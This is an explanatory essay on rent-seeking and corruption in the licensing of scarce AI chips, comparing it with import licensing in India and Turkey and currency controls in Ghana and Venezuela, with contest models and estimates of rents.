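# Corruption and rent-seeking in the licensing of scarce AI compute

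## Why permission to buy AI chips is worth paying for

Compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence models. Most of it comes from AI chips, which are processors built for this work, such as Nvidia's H200. Governments have begun to restrict who may buy, export or use these chips, usually by requiring a licence. When buyers want more chips than the rules allow, the licence itself becomes worth money. Some firms will openly pay lobbyists and lawyers to help them get one. Others will bribe an official, ask a friend for a favour or get the chips without a licence.

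Governments have issued similar permissions to import machinery, buy foreign currency at the official rate, export textiles, broadcast on a radio frequency, register a car and emit sulphur dioxide. Those older systems ran long enough for auditors, courts and economists to see how people behaved under them. AI chip licensing has a much shorter record and began in earnest just as the chips became very hard to get.

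### The chip shortage of 2026

An AI chip has three main ingredients: logic dies that do the calculations, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feeds them data quickly, and advanced packaging that joins the two. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, shows that few firms supply each one. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the logic wafers from which the dies are cut and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. A shortage of any ingredient delays the finished chip.

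The main bottleneck in AI chip production has changed over time. In late 2024 and early 2025 it was packaging, until TSMC expanded its packaging lines. Memory ran short next, as Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025. Logic wafers were easier to get because those four designers used only about 11 percent of the most advanced capacity in 2024 and 2025 and could outbid phone and PC makers for more. Wafer supply has since tightened. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that TSMC has run its 3-nanometre lines near or above full capacity since late 2025, partly by putting off maintenance, and that customers have booked its 2-nanometre capacity through 2028.

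CNAS attributes much of the manufacturers' reluctance to build more factories to past losses. During the pandemic, customers ordered the same chips twice over to be sure of getting some, and the manufacturers that expanded to meet those orders ended up with idle factories and heavy losses. Repeated cycles like this have reduced the number of significant memory producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. So although spending on AI took off after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, TSMC and the big memory firms invested less in 2023 and 2024 than they had in 2022. They are spending heavily now, but a new factory takes two to four years to build. HBM strains supply further because a gigabyte of it uses three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Demand is still growing, and five American companies plan almost 700 billion dollars of capital spending in 2026, most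 of it on AI infrastructure. Old chips normally get cheaper, but the shortage has helped make the rental price of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2023, higher in spring 2026 than it had been several years before.

In May, CNAS expected the supply chain to stay tight through at least the end of 2026. Later forecasts run longer. TSMC told investors in October that it saw no sign of weakening demand and expected 2027 to be even tighter (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, in Korean). The head of the Taiwanese memory company Team Group expects the worst of the memory shortage to last through mid-2027 and thinks supply is unlikely to match demand before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). As sellers, both companies gain when customers fear running out. But TSMC's forecast deserves more weight than most because the company sent its own teams to check American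 power supplies and data centre construction, and is putting 60 to 64 billion dollars into capital spending this year.

### How governments ration chips

Licences to buy AI chips become valuable when a government rations the chips, because permission to buy is then scarce too. In a shortage without rationing, if sellers charge whatever the market will bear, the chips go to the highest bidders and officials have nothing to sell.

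*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large data centres are hard to hide, computing power is easy to measure, a handful of firms dominate production, and a seller can physically withhold a chip. The last property matters most to the value of a licence, because a buyer without a chip has to get one from somebody. Permission to use an algorithm would fetch little once it leaked, since anyone could then copy it.

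Export licences are the oldest form of chip rationing. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides whether a particular buyer abroad may have a particular chip. Some of its tests require considerable judgement. For example, under recent policy on the H200, an exporter must show that sales to China will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. Country caps instead limit how much compute may go to a whole nation. The "diffusion rule" that the outgoing Biden administration proposed in January 2025 sorted the world into allies without restrictions, countries of concern that could buy almost nothing, and a large middle group that Brookings describes as facing quantity limits and heavy paperwork.

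Two further forms are mostly proposals. A chip quota would fix the number of chips that each company could buy or use over some period. A permit for large training runs would restrict how companies use chips but not whether they can buy them. Sastry and colleagues discuss a version in which several parties must approve a risky run, as well as "compute caps" that limit how many chips can be wired together. They disagree among themselves about which of these ideas would be desirable, and they list evasion and the concentration of power among the risks.

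### Quota rent

Economists call the money value of a rationed permission a quota rent. If v is what one unit of the good is worth to a buyer, p is the price its holder paid for it and Q is the quantity the rules allow, then the rent is

R = (v − p) × Q.

In an invented example, a government allows 100,000 AI chips into a country. Each chip is worth 50,000 dollars to a buyer there, because it can earn that much through rentals or better products, and the seller charges 30,000 dollars. The gap is 20,000 dollars a chip, so the total rent is 2 billion dollars. Nobody has produced anything to earn that sum. It exists because the rule keeps out further chips, which would push a chip's value to buyers down towards the seller's price.

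For a training permit, v is the value of a unit of compute in the run that needs permission, and p is what the developer pays for that unit. In real markets v differs between buyers and nobody publishes it, so any estimate of a rent is rough. Rents can be very large. Anne Krueger, the American economist who coined the term "rent-seeking" in her work on import licensing, estimated that rents on Turkish imports in 1968 were about 15 percent of national output.

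The chip maker can take part of the rent in this formula by raising its price. Suppose licensed buyers would pay 50,000 dollars a chip and the maker raises its price from 30,000 to 45,000. The buyers' rent falls to 500 million dollars and the maker collects the other 1.5 billion. Buyers will then pay much less for a licence, and the maker gains its own reason to lobby for a bigger quota. Chip suppliers have profited from the present shortage. *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that SK Hynix's profit margins rose as it moved towards HBM. TSMC kept 66.4 percent of its revenue after production costs in the third quarter of 2026. But suppliers do not always charge as much as they could. CNAS reports that TSMC has reserved capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even at lower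 prices. When a maker charges less than it could, more of the rent stays with whoever gets the permission.

When the chipmaker itself holds the export licence, the licence is worth the extra money the chips earn abroad compared with what they would earn elsewhere, and in a shortage they can earn a lot elsewhere. In March 2026, with H200 sales to China stalled by regulatory uncertainty, Nvidia switched manufacturing capacity from the H200 to its next generation of chips, for which it had firm American orders. If a maker could sell the same chip for 30,000 dollars at home and 45,000 abroad, the licence would be worth 15,000 dollars a chip. If home buyers bid the price up to 40,000, it would be worth only 5,000. A worldwide shortage can therefore make a licence less valuable to the seller even as it becomes more valuable to the foreign buyer.

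### What people spend to win a rent

Rent-seeking means spending effort or money to win a rent instead of producing something. The idea grew out of attempts in the 1950s and 1960s to measure how much monopolies and tariffs cost society. The estimates were tiny, at 0.07 and 0.01 percent of national output in two studies of American monopoly. In his 1967 paper *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*, Gordon Tullock argued that these measurements missed a large part of the cost.

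Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, gives the example of a firm that could earn a monopoly profit of 100 dollars if its rivals left the market, and spends 99 dollars to drive them out. Its accounts then show a profit of one dollar, so an economist looking at them concludes that the monopoly hardly matters, although the firm used 99 dollars of resources to get it. Theft has the same structure. A stolen radio is merely a transfer from one person to another, but the thief's time and the victim's locks are resources used up because the radio can be stolen.

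Seven years later Krueger, in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, reached the same idea independently by studying import licences. She reasoned that people will keep entering a licensed trade as long as it pays better than ordinary work. Each new entrant takes a share of a fixed quantity of imports, so average earnings fall, and entry stops when they match the ordinary wage. By then the entire rent goes to supporting people the trade does not need. In her model the total rent equals the ordinary wage multiplied by the number of surplus people, so an estimate of the rent is also an estimate of the waste.

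Krueger argued that bribery wastes resources even though the bribe itself only moves money from a businessman to an official, because people also compete for the jobs that attract bribes. They will collect degrees they would not otherwise want, or stay unemployed while they wait for a government post.

Her model lets anyone join. Where the number of applicants is fixed, as it may well be for AI chips, the standard tool is a contest, which Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, surveys. Suppose n equal firms compete for a rent R, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent. A firm that spends x while the others together spend Y expects to gain

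R × x / (x + Y) − x.

It will keep spending until one more dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when R × Y / (x + Y)² = 1. Since the firms are alike, Y is (n − 1) times x, and the condition reduces to

x = R(n − 1)/n².

Five firms chasing the 2 billion dollars of the invented case would each spend 320 million, or 1.6 billion between them. Each has a one-in-five chance of the prize, worth 400 million on average, and so expects to come out just 80 million ahead. The waste grows with the field:

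| Applicants | Each spends | All spend together | Share of the rent spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $500 million | $1.0 billion | 50% |
| 5 | $320 million | $1.6 billion | 80% |
| 10 | $180 million | $1.8 billion | 90% |
| 20 | $95 million | $1.9 billion | 95% |

The result also holds when firms share the prize because, as Corchón points out, the chance of winning can equally represent a share of it. This fits a quota that officials divide among several buyers.

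How much firms spend depends on how far money sways the decision, which Corchón's more general formula represents with an exponent, ε. At ε = 1 the formula gives the figures in the table. At ε = 0.5 the five firms spend 800 million dollars in all, and at ε = 0 spending has no effect on the outcome, so a sensible firm spends nothing. The formula also implies that if lobbying becomes more expensive for every firm, they buy proportionately less of it and total spending stays the same. A government that wants to cut the spending has to shrink the rent or make its officials harder to influence.

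The theory of how much people spend to win a rent is firmer than the evidence. Krueger measured the size of rents in India and Turkey but, as Henderson notes in an encyclopedia entry on rent-seeking, did not estimate what share of those rents people spent trying to win them. Tullock later thought, tentatively, that such spending was not very large in democracies. If he was right, officials there may be hard to sway, or most firms may doubt that trying would work. The 1.6 billion is best read as what equal firms would spend if money influenced decisions in direct proportion.

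### Four ways to compete, and three decisions to buy

Rent-seeking can be legal or illegal, and much of the difficulty in judging a licensing system is telling the two apart. Lobbying, in which a firm pays people to argue its case to officials and lawmakers, is legal. Bribery is giving an official money or another benefit in return for a decision. Tullock, summarising Krueger's argument, observed that competing firms would presumably pay bribes up to the amount of the rent they expected to win. Favouritism means that licences go to the well connected without a bribe, or without one that anyone can prove. A minister who approves an old colleague's application may have taken nothing for it. Evasion means avoiding the official who issues licences. The buyer smuggles the chips, files false paperwork or rents computing time on somebody else's allocation.

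In practice, the line between bribery and legal influence is blurred. Krueger lists ways businessmen improved their chances of getting a licence, including trips to the capital, bribery, hiring officials' relatives and giving officials jobs when they retire. A retirement job may be a delayed bribe or an ordinary hire of someone who knows the rules, and outsiders often cannot tell which.

Bribery and favour can influence three kinds of official decision. Eligibility decisions determine who may apply, such as which countries count as friendly or which companies qualify as trusted buyers. A firm can gain by getting itself onto the list or by keeping a rival off it. Allocation decisions determine who gets how much, and people who talk about buying a licence usually mean these. Enforcement decisions, made by customs officers, inspectors, investigators and prosecutors, determine who is caught.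 An inspector who never visits a data centre can be worth as much to a smuggler as a signed licence. Enforcement is an especially weak point for AI chips because, as CNAS notes, officials cannot confirm where exported chips end up without location checks or some other form of monitoring.

Krueger showed that banning an import outright can do a country less economic harm than a quota, since nobody wastes resources competing for licences. But a ban still leaves a gap between what the good is worth inside the country and what it costs abroad, so the temptation to corruption moves entirely from licensing to enforcement.

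### Ways of handing out permits

Governments have used five main methods to allocate a limited number of permits.

- Under case-by-case review, officials decide each application on its merits, with room for judgement.
- Under first come, first served, officials grant applications in the order they arrive until the quota runs out.
- Grandfathering gives permits free to existing users in proportion to their past use.
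- A lottery gives permits by chance among eligible applicants.
- An auction sells permits to the highest eligible bidders.

Firms compete differently under each method of allocating licences. Case-by-case review gives them the most reason to try to influence officials. First come, first served rewards speed and advance knowledge of when applications open. Grandfathering rewards whatever officials use to measure past use, which can have perverse effects if firms can still increase it. Krueger described systems that allocated import licences in proportion to factory capacity, which gave even firms with idle machinery good reason to build more. A chip quota based on data centre capacity would give AI companies a similar reason to build half-empty data centres.

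A lottery comes closest to the contest with ε at zero, because spending cannot improve the odds of any one ticket, though it can buy more tickets. Krueger argued that when governments split import licences among all applicants in proportion to their applications, the trade would attract too many firms, each too small to be efficient. Lotteries can similarly attract sham applicants, especially when permits are transferable, meaning that the holder may lawfully sell or lease them, because a winner with no use for chips can sell the permit. A strict eligibility test is the obvious remedy, but it creates a dilemma that Krueger recognised. Limiting who may compete reduces waste, but it visibly favours one group and looks less fair than letting everyone in.

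An auction is the most direct way to deal with allocation. If the government in the invented case sells its 100,000 permits and bidders compete properly, each permit should fetch close to 20,000 dollars, and about 2 billion dollars goes to the treasury. Anyone who courts the officials running the sale then has little to gain.

Companies can still buy influence over the other two decisions, which are who is eligible for permits and how the rules are enforced. Suppose a few large firms persuade the government to set an eligibility rule that shuts out most of their rivals, and the permits then sell for 5,000 dollars each. The public collects 500 million dollars and the remaining bidders keep 1.5 billion, even if the sale followed every rule. The auction also doesn't reduce the incentive to bribe enforcers. A company that gets a chip without a permit still pays 30,000 dollars for something worth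 50,000, so it can offer a customs officer up to 20,000 dollars a chip to look away, just as it could if the permits were free.

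## Import licences in India and Turkey

India rationed imports by licence for more than three decades, and Krueger's main evidence on rent-seeking came from India and Turkey. India tightened its controls after it ran short of foreign exchange in 1956 and 1957. Importers needed this foreign currency, which the country earned from exports or received as aid, to pay their suppliers. The official exchange rate overvalued the rupee and made imports artificially cheap, so firms wanted to import far more than the country could pay for.

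### Sharing out the foreign exchange

Every six months a branch of the Finance Ministry estimated how much foreign exchange India would have. It set aside money for debt repayments and embassies, and then usually for food, fertiliser, petroleum and defence. *Import Control Policy* (Bhagwati and Srinivasan, 1975) describes how the rest was divided around 1965, when the system was most elaborate. Ministries took a share for the state enterprises they ran, an Iron and Steel Controller took another, and an adviser in the Commerce Ministry received a block for private industry's raw materials and spare parts. Officials then split each block by industry and by firm.

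A firm also needed a licence, usually from the Chief Controller of Imports and Exports. Traders applied for "established importer" licences and factories applied for "actual user" licences, which covered materials for their own production. Machinery needed a separate licence. For each application, a sponsoring agency had to certify that the import was essential, and a clearing agency had to confirm that no Indian producer made the item. If one did, officials refused the import, however poor or expensive the Indian version was. A new factory needed further approvals. The 1991 Project's *Final Report of the Industries Development Procedures Committee*, which summarises a 1964 official inquiry, lists separate approvals for the project itself, imported machinery, foreign partners, fundraising and raw materials.

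Officials lacked the information to make these decisions well. The Directorate General of Technical Development, which handled the larger private firms, had more than 5,000 plants on its books and incomplete records of what Indian suppliers could make. It also could not rank industries, since each had some claim to priority. Bhagwati and Srinivasan found that officials fell back on "fair" shares, in proportion to a firm's installed capacity, workforce or past imports. Officials still scrutinised every application, which caused delay but added little judgement. American officials face a similar difficulty with the H200, since Nvidia knows far better than they do whether a sale to China will reduce supplies in the United States.

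The formulas did not stop favouritism. When foreign exchange ran short and officials cut allocations, the cuts fell harder on small firms than on large, well-connected ones, although the government defended the system as protecting small business.

### Factories built for the licence

Sharing imports by installed capacity could make it profitable to build plant that never runs. Suppose ten identical factories share 1,000 tonnes of imported steel a year, and a tonne is worth 1,000 rupees more inside India than the licence holder pays for it. Each factory gets 100 tonnes. If one owner doubles his plant, he has two of the eleven equal units of capacity, and his share rises to about 182 tonnes. The extra 82 tonnes are worth about 82,000 rupees a year to him. He will build if the new plant costs less than that to finance and maintain each year, even if he never uses it. If plant is cheap enough,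 the other nine owners will do the same. Each then gets 100 tonnes again, and the ten factories have twice the capacity but no more imported steel. This is the contest described earlier, with the owners spending their money on machinery.

Jagdish Bhagwati and Padma Desai argued in their 1970 book on Indian planning that a factory owner who wanted to expand output with his existing machines had to buy materials at the high market price, usually on the black market, but could get them at the official price if he built more capacity. Bhagwati, Srinivasan and Panchamuki (1975), in *Static Allocational and Efficiency Impact on Growth*, thought another incentive mattered even more. Controls kept competitors out and prices high, so a firm could make a large profit with most of its machines idle. A newcomer would therefore gladly enter an industry that already had excess capacity if the government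 let it in, which made the licence to build valuable too.

Their estimates of idle capacity, averaged over 1961 to 1964, depend heavily on how many shifts a factory ought to work:

| Industry | Idle, if factories worked the desirable number of shifts | Idle, at the shifts they actually worked |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 56.2% | 26.0% |
| Metal products | 54.8% | 20.0% |
| Transport equipment | 42.4% | 16.9% |
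| Non-electrical machinery | 30.5% | 13.1% |
| Food products | 15.1% | 12.7% |
| Textiles | 7.6% | 6.9% |

These figures rest largely on official data, which the licensing system distorted. Owners exaggerated their capacity to get bigger licences, and officials refused to recognise new capacity because doing so would increase the claims for licences. Bhagwati and colleagues called the official estimates "almost meaningless" and gave more weight to interviews and company reports. Both indicated that idle plant was worst in engineering and chemicals, which relied heavily on imported materials. Strikes and power cuts also stopped machines. The capacity rule very probably caused large-scale waste, but nobody has a reliable figure for it.

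### What the licences were worth

The best early evidence on the price of a licence comes from the Committee on Prevention of Corruption, which the Indian government appointed in 1962 under the parliamentarian K. Santhanam. In its 1964 report, the committee put the value of import licences at 100 to 500 percent of their face value, so a licence to import goods costing 100 rupees was itself worth 100 to 500 rupees. These were largely black-market values, because most holders could not legally sell their licences.

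Krueger used a more cautious figure, valuing the licences at 75 percent of India's imports in 1964, or 10.3 billion rupees. She added 3 billion for goods whose price or distribution the state controlled, such as steel and cement, and smaller sums for rationed bank credit, the railways and public investment. The total was 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3 percent of a national income of 201 billion. Import licences alone come to about 5 percent, so writers who quote the 7.3 percent as the cost of import licensing overstate her result. But she left out licences to invest because she had no sound way to value them. If she had valued import licences at the committee's lower figure of 100 percent, the total would have been 9 percent of national income, and at 500 percent it would have been more than a third.

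Krueger had much better data for Turkey, covering goods that made up about a tenth of imports in 1968. These goods cost 547 million lira at the border and 1,443 million after duties, taxes and landing charges, and wholesalers sold them for 3,568 million. Krueger allowed a 50 percent markup for the normal costs of wholesaling, which left 1,404 million as the value of the licences, or about 2.6 times the border price. Imports were 6 percent of national income, so if the other nine-tenths resembled her sample, the rents came to about 15 percent of national income. The markup is the weak point, because allowing 100 percent would reduce the estimate to about 7.5 percent. Krueger called her estimates for both countries "somewhat rough".

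India's devaluation of June 1966 gives some independent evidence on who collected the rent. The price of a dollar rose from 4.75 to 7.50 rupees, which made imports much more expensive for licence holders. Bhagwati and Srinivasan report that the market premium on several imports fell sharply, while the prices of finished goods hardly rose. Firms had evidently been charging customers the most they would pay and keeping the benefit of cheap materials. More foreign aid and then a recession made the later figures harder to interpret, but the pattern was clear in the first three months.

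### How much of the rent was wasted

Krueger counted the whole rent as waste, on condition that people really do compete for it. Marginal Revolution's *Corruption and the history of development economics* (2012) therefore treats her figures as only an upper limit. (The post also credits the Indian figure to Turkey, a sign of how loosely people quote these numbers.)

Bribes are the main reason to think the true waste was smaller. Suppose a licence is worth 100 rupees, and the winning firm spends 60 on a bribe and 40 on travel and agents. Only the 40 rupees use up resources, because the bribe is a transfer. Krueger argued that people also compete for the jobs that bring in bribes, but this raises the waste to the full 100 only if would-be officials spend a total of 60 rupees competing and what they buy has no other use. A degree taken to impress a ministry may still make someone a better engineer,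 and few people compete for a post reserved for a minister's relative.

The share wasted also depends on how officials hand out the licences. Under the capacity rule, firms spent money on steel, concrete and machinery, which is a real loss. Where officials based shares on past imports, established firms could do little to increase theirs, so they had less reason to spend. India used both rules, so the waste was probably well below 7.3 percent of national income, though no one has measured it.

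Mohammad and Whalley's later paper, *Rent Seeking in India* (1984), gives a much higher estimate of the cost, 30 to 45 percent of national output in 1980–81. It counts controls on capital, goods and labour as well as trade. Like Krueger, it assumes that the waste equals the value of the rents, so its estimate shows how much of the economy the state was rationing but cannot confirm that assumption.

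Even an upper estimate of rent-seeking can understate the total harm from licensing, because the price of a licence does not reflect losses from inefficiency or barriers to new technology. Each Indian firm got only its allotted share of materials, so an efficient firm could not legally obtain an inefficient firm's supplies, and neither had much reason to cut costs. Marginal Revolution describes barriers to new technology as the real cost of rent-seeking and corruption.

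### Do bribes send licences to the best firms?

Some scholars have argued that bribery undoes part of the damage. Nathaniel Leff wrote in 1964 that when a government has made a bad decision, corruption may produce a better one. Francis Lui modelled this idea mathematically in 1985 as a queue in which the people who lose most by waiting pay most to move forward. By this reasoning, the firm that can earn most from a tonne of steel can offer the biggest bribe for an import licence, so the steel goes to the firm that would have won it at auction.

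Kaufmann and Wei (1999), in *Does "Grease Money" Speed Up the Wheels of Commerce?*, reply that this takes the amount of red tape as given, when the officials who collect the bribes can create more of it. In their model an official first sets a burden h for a particular firm. The firm then pays a bribe b, which leaves it with an actual burden of

r = h − s(b),

where s(b) is the relief the bribe buys. Each extra rupee buys a little less relief than the one before. If h is fixed, paying more reduces the burden, as Leff and Lui supposed. But the official wants the largest possible bribe, so he raises h to the point where the firm would rather give up. Firms that can bear more then face a higher h and pay a larger bribe. Because relief grows more slowly than the burden, they also end up with more red tape.

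The Santhanam Committee had described something very similar in India. According to the extract in IAS Exam Portal's *Gist of Important National Administrative Committees Report*, "speed money" had become fairly common in the granting of licences and permits. Most people who paid it just wanted their file to move and weren't seeking anything unlawful. Some staff had learned to do nothing until they were paid. One senior civil servant said clerks would tell an applicant his order had gone through, then hold back the document until he paid. The committee concluded that speed money had become a serious cause of delay.

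Kaufmann and Wei tested the argument on three surveys of firms, the largest covering 3,866 firms in 73 countries. In one survey, which used seven-point scales, firms that rated bribery one point higher than others in the same country also rated the time their managers spent with officials about a quarter of a point higher. In another, bribery was associated with a higher cost of capital. Some managers might have rated everything badly, so Kaufmann and Wei adjusted for each manager's tendency to complain, measured by ratings of public services such as roads and electricity. The link with bribery barely changed.

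A link of this kind can't show which way the cause runs, since the firms that officials harass most may have the most reason to pay. The surveys also asked how common irregular payments were, so Kaufmann and Wei had to assume that the answers reflected the firm's own experience. *Deals and Delays*, a later study by Caroline Freund, Mary Hallward-Driemeier and a co-author, criticises them for not looking at actual waiting times. It uses surveys from 107 countries to test three predictions of the idea that bribes speed up officials: firms asked for bribes should wait less, firms with the most to lose from delay should pay more often and wait less, and bribes should help most where regulation is heaviest. It finds that the data fit none of these predictions.

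This is strong evidence that bribes don't reduce delays, but speed is only part of Leff and Lui's case. The surveys do not show whether the licences end up with the most productive firms. There are reasons to doubt it in India, since a bribe rewards willingness to break the law as well as ability to use the steel, and Bhagwati and Srinivasan thought newcomers and honest applicants there were the least likely to pay the clerks.

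They did think that black-market sales of licensed materials between firms often improved efficiency. These sales moved supplies to factories that could use them better than officials had foreseen. This benefit comes from resale, so a government can get it without corruption by making licences transferable. But resale also let some small paint makers stay in business as dealers, selling their allocated materials instead of making paint. India's Public Accounts Committee (1970), a parliamentary body, dealt with a cruder abuse. Certain buyers acquired import entitlements from leather merchants and used them to bring in worthless goods at about 149 times their assessed value. The country lost 15 million rupees of foreign exchange, and obtaining that foreign exchange was presumably the buyers' aim.

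### What changed in 1991

India's government accepted 106 of the Santhanam Committee's 137 recommendations, according to the Central Bureau of Communication's *Santhanam Committee*, but the licences remained. The committee had blamed corruption on officials' discretion, and its terms of reference excluded ministers. In a 2024 interview quoted in Econlib's *Anne O. Krueger*, Krueger recalled that protected firms in India and Turkey wanted still more protection.

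Another foreign exchange crisis finally led India to dismantle the system. In July 1991 it devalued the rupee and abolished industrial licensing for all but 18 industries. It also gave exporters import entitlements that they could sell openly, so a market briefly set the price of permission to import. In 1992 it ended import licensing for most machinery and raw materials. Import licences for consumer goods lasted until 2001.

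Devaluation and free entry both reduced the rent, because devaluation made foreign currency more expensive for importers and free entry brought in more goods, which lowered what each was worth. Officials no longer had an allocation to sell for goods on the free list. But tariffs remained high, and exporters could still get "advance licences" to import their inputs free of duty. The Public Accounts Committee (1997) describes a version from 1992–93 that capped the total value of a firm's imports and let it choose freely among most of the listed inputs. The value of that licence came from the duty it saved, so an exporter gained most by using it on the inputs with the highest tariffs.

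## Foreign currency in Venezuela and Ghana, and Iraqi oil under UN sanctions

An Indian import licence was valuable largely because it came with foreign currency at the official rate. The value of a permission is easier to measure when a government rations the currency itself, because dollars are interchangeable and usually have a black-market price. The street premium is the percentage by which the black-market price of a dollar exceeds the official price. Kiguel and O'Connell (1995) tracked it in a sample of countries from 1970 to 1989 and found that it rose as governments short of foreign currency tightened their controls. In Ghana and Tanzania it stayed high for years.

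### What a cheap dollar is worth

Dordunoo (1994), in *The Foreign Exchange Market and the Dutch Auction System in Ghana*, records an official rate of 2.75 cedis to the dollar at the end of 1982 and a street rate of 120. A trader with permission to buy 1,000 dollars paid 2,750 cedis for them and could resell them for 120,000. The rent was

(120 − 2.75) × 1,000 = 117,250 cedis,

and a trader who meant to resell could offer an official almost that much for the permission. He could also keep most of the dollars. He needed to sell only 23 of them on the street to get his 2,750 cedis back, which left him with 977 that had cost him nothing. If e is the official rate and s the street rate, the share he could keep is 1 − e/s. It shrinks as the two rates converge, as Dordunoo's figures for later years show:

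| Year | Official rate (cedis per dollar) | Street rate | Street premium | Share of the dollars a buyer could keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 2.75 | 120.00 | 4,264% | 98% |
| 1983 | 30.00 | 97.00 | 223% | 69% |
| 1986 | 90.01 | 181.70 | 102% | 50% |
| 1987 | 166.50 | 219.99 | 32% | 24% |
| 1988 | 212.10 | 263.63 | 24% | 20% |
| 1990 | 331.15 | 342.14 | 3% | 3% |

The street rate probably overstates the rent a little, since part of it pays black-market dealers for the risk of arrest.

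A firm with real imports could collect the rent by overstating what they cost. For example, a hypothetical firm at the 1986 rates wants a machine that costs 100,000 dollars. It asks the supplier for an invoice of 150,000, buys that many dollars at the official rate, pays for the machine and keeps the other 50,000. Those extra dollars cost it 4.5 million cedis, and it can sell them for 9.1 million. Customs will charge duty on the inflated invoice, but a 50 percent tariff takes back only 2.25 million of the gain. Overinvoicing is profitable whenever the street premium is higher than the tariff. A firm can also import nothing at all if it has an invoice and a customs officer who will not check the shipment. Chip smugglers misstate their paperwork too, but they do it to hide the goods.

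### Venezuela's briefcase companies

Venezuela introduced exchange controls in 2003 and made a new agency, CADIVI, mainly responsible for them. For the next decade, firms needed CADIVI's approval to buy dollars at the official rate to pay for imports. A Spanish-language investigation, *Las 247 sancionadas* (2015), places this system at the centre of one of the largest corruption cases in the country's history.

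The simplest fraud was to import nothing. *There IS Too Much Money To Be Made In THe Bolivarian Revolution* (2014), a post on the Venezuela blog The Devil's Excrement, describes companies that bought dollars at the official rate of 6.3 bolivars for goods they never meant to import, then sold some of the dollars at the street rate. If the street rate had been ten times the official one, a company could have recovered its bolivars by selling 10 cents of each dollar and kept the other 90.

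To do this, people needed companies that could apply. Venezuelans called the shells they used *empresas de maletín*, or briefcase companies. The Caracas newspaper El Nacional (2014) found people selling and renting out newly formed ones. It also reported that in 2012 a group of young businessmen from Barquisimeto won approval for 61.7 million dollars for half a dozen companies, all founded between late 2009 and mid-2011. The exchange agency later asked some of those companies to explain how they had used the money, but this does not establish that they misused it.

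Other firms brought in just enough to satisfy an inspector. Alejandro Rebolledo, an expert interviewed by El Nacional, said that under exchange controls criminals commonly bought useless goods at high prices to make a deal look genuine. The newspaper thought some had also benefited from officials who deliberately ignored what was in the cargo. The buyers of India's leather import entitlements had used the same trick.

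The best-known estimates of the losses come from two senior officials, Jorge Giordani, a former planning and finance minister, and Edmée Betancourt, a former head of the central bank. According to El Nacional, they said briefcase companies had received between 25 and 30 billion dollars. *Las 247 sancionadas* gives more than 25 billion over three years, and The Devil's Excrement gives 20 billion for 2012 alone. These figures are not independent, since all of them go back to statements by the same officials. Giordani and Betancourt had good access to the records and were embarrassing a government they had served, which makes their admission more credible. But neither explained how they reached the figure, and as of 2014 no authority had published a full count of the companies involved.

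The authorities were slow to identify anyone. In March 2014 the vice-president promised to publish a list of the companies involved in currency offences. In July the agency that had replaced CADIVI released about a thousand names, but these were companies it had asked to account for dollars received since 2012. Prosecutors said they were investigating 782 companies and named 166 of them. President Nicolás Maduro also promised a commission to find out how people had evaded the controls. Transparencia Venezuela's *What happened with the Cadivi case?* notes that the commission never made clear whether it had identified any culprits.

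### The treasurer's price

American courts did more, because much of the money ended up in the United States. The best-documented case there involves a different route to cheap dollars, a bond market that brokerage houses ran between 2003 and 2010. It let investors profit from the difference between the government's two official exchange rates and the street rate. *The 'Savage Years'*, an investigation by the international journalism network OCCRP, reports that many people earned billions of dollars this way and moved the money into Swiss banks, Miami apartments and yachts.

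Alejandro Andrade, once a bodyguard to President Hugo Chávez, was national treasurer from 2007 to 2011 and helped decide who got this business. He pleaded guilty in Florida to conspiring to launder money and received a ten-year prison sentence in 2018. The Justice Department's *Former Venezuelan National Treasurer Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison* puts the bribes in the conspiracy at more than 1 billion dollars. OCCRP's *Ex-Venezuelan Treasurer Sentenced for Taking $1B in Bribes* reports that he admitted taking bribes to choose who would carry out the government's currency deals at favourable rates. Bloomberg's *Venezuela's Ex-Treasurer Gets 10 Years for $1 Billion Bribe Plot* lists homes, cars, luxury watches and champion horses among the payments.

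As treasurer, Andrade was selling allocation decisions. In January 2019 the US government imposed sanctions on seven people and a number of companies over a currency scheme. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Targets Venezuela Currency Exchange Network Scheme Generating Billions of Dollars* (2019) valued the scheme at more than 2.4 billion dollars. If Andrade's bribes came from the same deals, he collected roughly two-fifths of the proceeds, and the people who paid him presumably kept the rest. The Treasury did not have to prove its figure in court, because sanctions are an administrative measure.

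In a later case reported by the Miami Herald, a US criminal affidavit alleges that in late 2014 a shell company lent Venezuela's state oil company bolivars worth 42 million dollars, which the oil company then repaid. Prosecutors call the loan a sham. A lender who buys bolivars at the street rate and is repaid in dollars at the official rate can keep the whole difference without applying to import anything. The lawyer for the man accused of arranging the loan did not respond to the newspaper. Lawyers for his cousin, whom the newspaper described as an unnamed co-conspirator, said that the cousin's money was legal and that he had broken no law.

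### Ghana's currency auctions

Ghana first used force to try to close the gap between its official and street exchange rates. The government fixed the cedi while prices at home rose much faster than abroad, and a committee allocated the official dollars through import licences. In June 1979 Jerry Rawlings took power and began a campaign against bribery and *kalabule*, the local word for black-market profiteering. By September his military council had executed three former heads of state and destroyed Makola, a large market in Accra. The street premium fell from 420 percent in 1979 to 304 percent in 1980, then rose to 1,718 percent in 1981. Rawlings took power again at the end of that year and tightened the controls, and the premium passed 4,000 percent.

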